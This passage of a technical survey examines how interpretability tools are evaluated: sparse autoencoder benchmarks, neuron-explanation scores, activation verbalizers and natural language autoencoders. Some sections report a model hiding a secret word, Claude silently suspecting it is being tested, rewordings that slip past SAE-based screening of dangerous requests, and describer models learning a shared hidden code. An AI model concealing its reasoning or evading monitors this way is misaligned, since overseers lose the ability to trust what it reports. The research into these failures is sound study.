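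They also found a case in Llama 3.1 8B that could easily mislead a researcher. The model is about 99% accurate on two-digit addition and could plausibly compute a carry. Rotations couldn't isolate a carry, but the slightly more flexible map could, and patching it changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. Ablating the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems to need these dimensions very little, if at all, for addition. Language models can partly compensate for an ablation, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses them. It also doesn't rule out a carry elsewhere in the network, perhaps in a non-linear form that these maps can't isolate.

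## Benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only to reproduce a network's activations, whereas researchers train alignment maps to produce a particular behaviour. An SAE's training doesn't specify which concepts it should find, so researchers rely on benchmark scores to judge whether it has found real ones.

### The objective and the scores

For an activation x, a basic SAE computes

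z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which determines how active each direction in the dictionary is. The second is the decoder, which adds up the active directions (the columns of W_dec) to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer directions active. Another common version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k most active directions.

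Researchers hope that the network builds each activation from a few feature directions, one per concept, and that a dictionary that can rebuild the activations from a few directions will contain those features. The objective doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network represents "thunder" as (1, 0) and "lightning" as (0, 1). Out of 100 texts, 18 mention both, one mentions only thunder, one mentions only lightning and 80 mention neither. An SAE with the single direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds 98 of the activations perfectly and explains 97% of the variance. But it has learned a "thunderstorm" feature that the network doesn't have and missed both "thunder" and "lightning".

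Researchers mostly use four kinds of score:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.
- Automatic interpretability is how well a language model can predict, from a written description of a direction, which texts activate it.
- Sparse probing is the accuracy of a probe that can use only a few of the SAE's directions, often just one, to detect a concept.
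- RAVEL tests targeted editing, for example whether changing the SAE's values for "Paris" can move the city to Japan while its people still speak French.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them, with settings matched to the data. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The TopK SAE recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version of the test.

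An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. The TopK result shows this failure isn't inevitable. TopK again did best on a second artificial benchmark, where the features are correlated. The average cosine similarity between its directions and the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many could be active at once, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three.

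Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's advantage as an artefact of the simplified data because, on a real language model, TopK SAEs with random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. But their main argument is that these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has learned real features. If that is right, the scores can't be used to show that TopK SAEs failed to learn them.

### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

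The tests with random parts used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, where the directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns when to activate them
- a frozen encoder, where random weights determine when each direction is active and only the directions can change
- a soft-frozen decoder, where each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value

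The best frozen score on automatic interpretability was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The best frozen scores were 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, and the trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. The frozen scores come from different versions, so no single frozen SAE necessarily comes this close to the trained one on all three tests. The table shows the scores for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma.

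| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one direction | Probing, five directions | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on RAVEL, and the 0.73 for RAVEL comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. The frozen decoder's random directions also contained some information about the network, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's real activations.

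RAVEL scores are also easy to misread. The score is the average of how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. On Llama, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. The fully trained version scored 0.527, barely better than doing nothing, so little can be inferred about the frozen SAE from the near-tie on that layer. The same is true of layer 19 of Gemma, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

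The trained SAEs usually scored better than the frozen ones by a statistically significant margin. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times on each score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one direction and in 20 on RAVEL. But the differences are small enough that a high score by itself is weak evidence of learned features.

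### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive of the three controls, and also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as

0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely. If it chooses one of the network's features, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 (in either direction), so the soft-frozen decoder can get much closer to a real feature than chance would allow.

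Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any of the 73,728 directions could reach an arbitrary feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the decoder must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions. But their calculation rules out only an exact match with the feature, not a cosine of 0.6, which may be enough for a successful edit.

They also tried stricter limits. The table adds their results for a completely frozen decoder, this time with directions drawn uniformly at random. The second column gives the highest cosine a direction could reach with a feature at right angles to its starting value.

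| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with such a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one direction | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (completely frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how stable the probing and RAVEL scores are between 0.80 and 0.95. But in the last row, where the remaining freedom is removed, the RAVEL score falls by 0.119, more than twice its drop between 0.80 and 0.95. Much of the edits' success seems to come from the small learned part of each direction.

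Probing doesn't show this pattern, probably because it depends on when a direction is active, which the encoder could learn in every row. Automatic interpretability also depends on this. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these two scores, and it did noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its directions had an interpretability score above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5), while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

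The 0.8 limit was based on how an ordinary SAE trained. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. This is reason to doubt that SAEs need to find new directions to reconstruct well. But if ordinary SAEs stay close to their starting values, a soft-frozen SAE is nearly the same as an ordinary one, so we would expect the two to score about the same.

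Korznikov and colleagues have changed how they present these results. The original abstract said that SAEs "fail at their core task" and don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract says instead that strong reconstruction isn't enough to guarantee that an SAE has recovered meaningful features, and the revised paper describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. The evidence supports this version better. (It also fits the finding by Heap and colleagues that interpretability scores can be similar for trained and random networks.)

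### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers who design SAEs mostly need scores for comparing one SAE with another. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. He set five requirements for a good metric:

- It should rise with the SAE's true quality, where researchers know what that is.
- It shouldn't get worse as the SAE trains.
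- It should give the same SAE about the same score each time.
- It should separate different SAEs by more than its own noise.
- It should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

Two metrics did especially badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are men. It then switches off the SAE directions most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the directions that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this damages that probe more than probes for other classes.

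Chanin trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. When the tests switched off 500 directions, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, so a researcher who trusted these scores would prefer an SAE that had barely been trained. At SCR's standard setting of ten directions, the SCR score also fell for two of the four SAEs.

Longer training might not improve an SAE, since reconstruction can improve without the right features. Chanin's tests on artificial data partly address this. He trained 35 SAEs on activations built from 16,384 known features and compared each metric with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. With 500 directions switched off, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with this match, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. With ten directions switched off, the correlation was +0.65, but 11 of the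 35 trained SAEs still scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE built from the true features. TPP's correlation at ten directions was about zero.

Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the concepts involved at least one feature common enough for the SAE to have learned it. But its scores reached their ceiling too early. With 16 directions, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test automatic interpretability or RAVEL this way because both need real language.

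To measure noise, he scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs that are each scored once should differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before anyone treats the difference as real. For ordinary sparse probing with one direction, the threshold is 0.035. By that standard, the gap of 0.03 between the trained and frozen SAEs in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues is no bigger than the gap that a single SAE might show between two runs. For automatic interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 would count as real. These comparisons are only rough, since the two studies used different SAEs and slightly different tests.

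Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ in one small detail. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds, and measured how much of the variation in each metric came from the choice of variant. Only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which was a poor guide to whether an SAE had the right features in the tests on artificial data. The other three were a version of RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing. On several of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

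The other 27 metrics aren't necessarily poor, because the four variants may be about equally good, and nobody knows which has the best features. But a researcher who scored each variant once would often have picked a winner by luck. The metrics' rankings of these similar SAEs were also barely correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different ones.

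Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric overall, although it was also poor at separating similar SAEs. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version, and tunes its probes more carefully. But a metric can rank trained SAEs well without showing that the best one has found the network's features. Probing accuracy could rise reliably with SAE quality and still be fairly high for an SAE with random parts.

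### Do different SAEs find the same features?

If a network has a fixed set of features, SAEs trained in different ways should find many of the same ones. Earlier work cited by Chanin found that SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports more encouraging results.

They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the features will approximately recover those most common in its training data. Larger dictionaries should keep those features and add rarer ones. The proof assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active directions and that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Training might not achieve that, which could partly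 explain why three of the four architectures recovered so little in the artificial test.

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

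The theory also predicts that broad features should return in large dictionaries. Researchers had found that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a bigger SAE, which suggested that the features depended only on dictionary size. Peng and colleagues tested three hierarchies, including geography and species, and found that one of the two largest dictionaries recovered the features best at every level. In some cases a broad feature faded at medium sizes and then came back.

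These results are evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary products of the training setup. They're weaker evidence that the features come from the network, because the SAEs might all be picking up structure in the text, as they may do with random networks. Repeating the comparison on embedding models with random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

### SAE probes against plain probes

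The 113 datasets in Chanin's preferred metric come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. They reasoned that if an SAE breaks activations into meaningful concepts, a probe built on those concepts should do better than a probe on the raw activations, especially when the training data are poor. With only a few examples, a probe limited to a few relevant concepts is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

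For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then uses it on the test data. They compared how well this researcher would do with and without SAE probes among the options. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more attempts. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average as a result.

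They then made the task harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | One class made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels were flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
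| Distribution shift | Test inputs were translated or otherwise altered (8 datasets) | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

One SAE probe failed under distribution shift for a clear reason. To detect the phrase "living room", it relied on a direction labeled as mentions of living rooms. That direction had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. Although its label suggested a concept, the direction responded mainly to the English words.

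Weak baselines can make SAE probes look much better than they are. When both kinds of probe used only the final token of a text, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on 2.2% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the SAE probes use each direction's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the raw-activation probes still used only the final token. The SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. When the raw-activation probes also used the whole text, through learned attention weights, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

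Kantamneni and Engels had made a similar mistake themselves. They first described the project in a post subtitled "Absolutely something!", which argued that probing might be a real use for SAEs. They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative" and that plain logistic regression worked as well as SAEs even in the case studies that had excited them most. In one of those, an SAE direction helped reveal that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. Logistic regression found the same kind of errors, although the single SAE direction was more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

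This is good evidence against using current SAEs as a general way to build better probes, but much weaker evidence about whether their directions match the network's features. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, while an ordinary probe can use all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the network's true features might offer only a mild advantage. They also probed a single layer for all 113 tasks, which may have hurt the SAE probes more than the ordinary ones, because an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals when a concept has a clean feature only at another layer.

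### Finding concepts that nobody specified

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) defends SAEs by pointing out that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. A probe for basketball players or a steering vector for the Golden Gate Bridge can be trained directly on examples, so an SAE has little to add. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after finding similar negative results.) SAEs should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

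Their best evidence comes from a study of why some news headlines get more clicks. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected directions that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models or skipping the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

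This kind of discovery doesn't require the SAE to describe the network accurately. Once researchers have a hypothesis from an SAE direction, they can label the headlines for that concept themselves and test whether it predicts clicks. They could get a true hypothesis even from a direction that misses half the relevant headlines. The success is therefore limited evidence about the SAE's accuracy, since the finding is about headlines and readers. An SAE with frozen parts might also generate useful hypotheses, and would make a good control.

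Peng, Movva and colleagues also give an example about a network. A language model wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and then a second ending in "rabbit". Directions for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. The SAE-like method produced an idea that few people would have thought to test, but most of the evidence for it came from the intervention.

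Without that second step, a discovered concept may be one that the network doesn't use. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows this in a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by stock option prices. Across random seeds, the SAE consistently seemed to find five groups of concepts, and probes on its directions could partly predict quantities such as the current price level. The researchers then patched individual directions and compared the effects with those of patching random directions. Only one group, which describes how far an option's strike price is from the market price, had a larger effect than the random directions, about 4.5 times as large.

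### How far an SAE can depart from its network

All of these scores are averages over ordinary inputs. Someone who uses an SAE to check for dangerous requests also needs to know how badly it can fail on unusual inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the SAE's most active directions suggest that a request is about culturing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they suggest workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

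They measured how common such changes are by comparing the 20 most active directions before and after rewording a sentence. The overlap between the two sets A and B is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For GPT-2's SAEs, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers, or about 11 shared directions out of 20, in a search for the most disruptive replacement of one word with a synonym. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or about 5 out of 20. Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with overlaps of 0.78 for synonym replacement and 0.54 for rephrasing.

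A change in the active directions doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the SAE. A dictionary synonym may not fit the sentence, and GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21% of the single-synonym cases. A faithful SAE should reflect such changes. Ladner and Althoff point out that an SAE whose most active directions never changed would get a perfect overlap while revealing nothing about the network.

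They therefore measured the gap between the SAE and the network separately. At a given layer, they took the activations for many rewordings of a sentence and considered the whole region between them. The SAE is δ-equivalent to the network if

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every activation h in that region and every coordinate i. Finding the smallest such δ exactly is usually infeasible, so they bounded it from both sides. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound, because the true δ must be at least as large as the worst error it finds. Software for verifying neural networks gives an upper bound, which is a mathematical proof that no activation in the region has a larger error.

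Ladner and Althoff proved that the error at layer 1 of GPT-2 stays below 1 in the typical case, which is about as much as rewording a sentence can change the network's own activations. The error was larger in later layers, where they think it may be too large for meaningful interpretation. The lower bound on the error rose along with the upper bound, so the increase isn't just due to looser proofs. The guarantee covers one layer at a time, and the region it covers can include activations that no actual sentence produces, so the worst-case error on real text could be smaller than the bound.

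Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE at layer 6 to keep its error small across the whole region. This lowered the proven bound by about 90% and reduced the number of active directions by 81%, to about 14 on average. But of the 20 most active directions, there were still only two or three that they could guarantee would survive rewording. They attribute this to GPT-2's own instability, which is plausible now that the SAE follows the network more closely. A smaller error doesn't show that the directions are GPT-2's own features, because the "thunderstorm" direction could also pass such a test on texts where thunder and lightning always occur together.

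## Prediction scores for written explanations of activations

Automatic interpretability, a common score for SAEs, depends on a written description of each direction. Researchers first used this kind of score for single neurons, and now have methods that translate whole activations into text. A description scores well if a reader can use it to make correct predictions, which can happen even when the description is wrong about the network.

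### The scoring loop

A neuron is a single unit whose output is one of the numbers in an activation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the texts on which it was most active and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so perfect predictions score 1. OpenAI reported that the descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

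A description that is too broad can get a high score. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the feature is either on or off, the description is "the word 'stop'", and the test uses ten texts of 20 tokens each. Five are top-activating texts that each contain "don't stop" once, and the other five are random texts that happen not to contain "stop". The description predicts every token correctly and scores 1. If we add five more texts with phrases like "bus stop", half of the predicted activations are wrong and the score falls to 0.70.

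Random texts rarely include the cases that would expose such a mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If a share p of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%, so the false half of the description will almost always go unnoticed.

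Even a description that predicts a neuron's activity perfectly may not explain what the neuron does. OpenAI points out that a neuron active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The description and its score would be the same in either case.

### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of texts can also determine what a neuron seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. The sentences from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A description based on one collection could predict the neuron's activations well on other texts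 from that collection but fail on the other collections.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, and 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in the top-activating sentences is weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept, because random directions have such patterns about as often.

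Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges its activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset mostly occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a theme. Some words became steadily more or less common as a particular neuron's activation increased, so a neuron can carry information that its top ten sentences don't reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

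### Precision, recall and causal effect

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had another model list words that fit each description, put the words into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

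Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored about zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information. But a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict a better result on this test (correlation −0.1). This is not very surprising, because all 300 neurons had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1. The test also counted any activity above zero, while GPT-4 had based its descriptions on the strongest activity, which probably lowered the recall.

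Huang and colleagues tested whether the network used the neurons as described by patching them, which means copying their values from one run of the model into another. For example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a set of neurons represents the year, copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers chose neurons by the GPT-4 score of their descriptions. On most tasks, patching these neurons had about as much effect as patching the same number of random ones. Patching neurons chosen for how closely their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect.

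The network's neurons therefore affected these answers, but the descriptions were little help in finding which ones. Huang and colleagues found no neuron that could change the model's behaviour by itself. Part of the problem may be that a neuron is too small a unit to describe in isolation.

### Scoring without a description

A low score can mean that the neuron or direction has no clear meaning, or only that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. In their main test, a judge sees four texts on which an SAE direction is active and one "intruder" on which it isn't, and must pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

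Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 directions and got 64% right, or 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of activity. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each direction had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. For scores based on descriptions, the correlation with the human results was 0.77 when a model used the description to predict whether a highlighted token activated the direction, but only 0.48 when it had to predict whether anything in the text did.

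In another version of the test, all the texts activated the same direction, but the intruder activated it at a different strength. A language model found a weakly activating text among strongly activating ones 51% of the time. This suggests that many directions don't mean the same thing at every strength, so a description based on the most strongly activating texts may not fit the rest.

Intruder tests measure whether the activating texts share a recognizable pattern. That is a reasonable definition of interpretability, but a high score isn't evidence that the network learned or uses the pattern. Random directions in BERT would probably score well too, and description scores can be high even for untrained networks.

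### Translating activations into text

Some newer methods use a language model, called a verbalizer, to put an activation's content into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model had been trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it, and the oracle revealed the word.

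A correct answer doesn't show that the verbalizer has read anything the target model worked out. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods on a popular benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts one activation into another run of a model, and LIT trains a verbalizer on the activations of every token. As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

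| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

LIT beat the control on some kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays, but not on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 64%. A verbalizer could therefore succeed on the benchmark by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The results don't prove that verbalizers work this way, but the benchmark can't rule it out.

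A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. Shuffling the facts among the people reduced accuracy to 3%, and using made-up names and facts reduced it to zero.

Another experiment reversed the setup, pairing a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts with a target model that hadn't. A faithful verbalizer shouldn't have been able to answer, but LIT got 12% to 45% right, depending on the question. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. The facts may also be hard for any method to read from the target's activations, which could partly explain why verbalizers failed when only the target had learned the facts. In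 a related experiment, a linear probe trained on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% right.

### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need a question, which can suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. As with an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error.

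The second model used the resulting descriptions to reproduce 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions also became more informative over the course of training, as measured by five tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. They use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

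Their interventions are better evidence that the descriptions relate to the model's processing. In one experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number, while the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The result has the usual limits of steering evidence, but the edit didn't simply add the desired answer to the description.

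The researchers also used NLAs to detect when Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety tests than on ordinary conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Someone reading the transcripts closely might notice the same differences. Steering Claude toward or away from awareness of testing also changed the descriptions as expected, with the prompts unchanged. This shows that the NLA responds to the activations. However, the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have detected the vector directly.

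### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, a description of an activation from a passage on Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, which is not possible for claims about the model's thoughts.

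A description can identify an activation without being accurate, and reconstruction does little to discourage a single false detail. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), a model had to match each description to one of 40 activations. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with one claim in each falsified. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation.

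In a more extreme experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started an NLA with deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an NLA that had started with plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The model writing the descriptions and the model reconstructing activations from them had apparently learned a shared code. The NLA developers' checks might miss such a code. They found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt reconstruction, but if "dogs" consistently stood for baking, the French word for "dogs" would too. Their NLAs started from sensible summaries, which makes such a code less likely, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

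Two studies, which used different target models, reached different conclusions about whether ordinary training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

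In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate without making them much vaguer. They found that some scores, such as how often descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

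### Comparing with a reader of the input

If the claim is that a description reveals something about the model beyond its input, the natural control is a reader who sees only the input. The quantity of interest is

gain = accuracy with the description − accuracy from the input alone

The result depends on which model reads the text or descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. This suggests that the activations contain information that Qwen can't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could infer the information without the descriptions. The verbalizer was also first trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,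 and may have learned to draw inferences that Qwen wouldn't. A copy of Qwen trained on the same summaries, but with the text as its input, would be a fairer control.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the control to behaviour that they hadn't planted. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Claude always saw the transcript, and in some conditions could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

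None of the three tools made predictions better than the transcript alone did, for either target model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after another model spent a night optimizing how Claude used the tools. The same kinds of tools had helped in tests with deliberately planted behaviours.

The tools changed Claude's predictions, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a description could be accurate about the activation without improving these predictions.

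## Benchmarks with planted features

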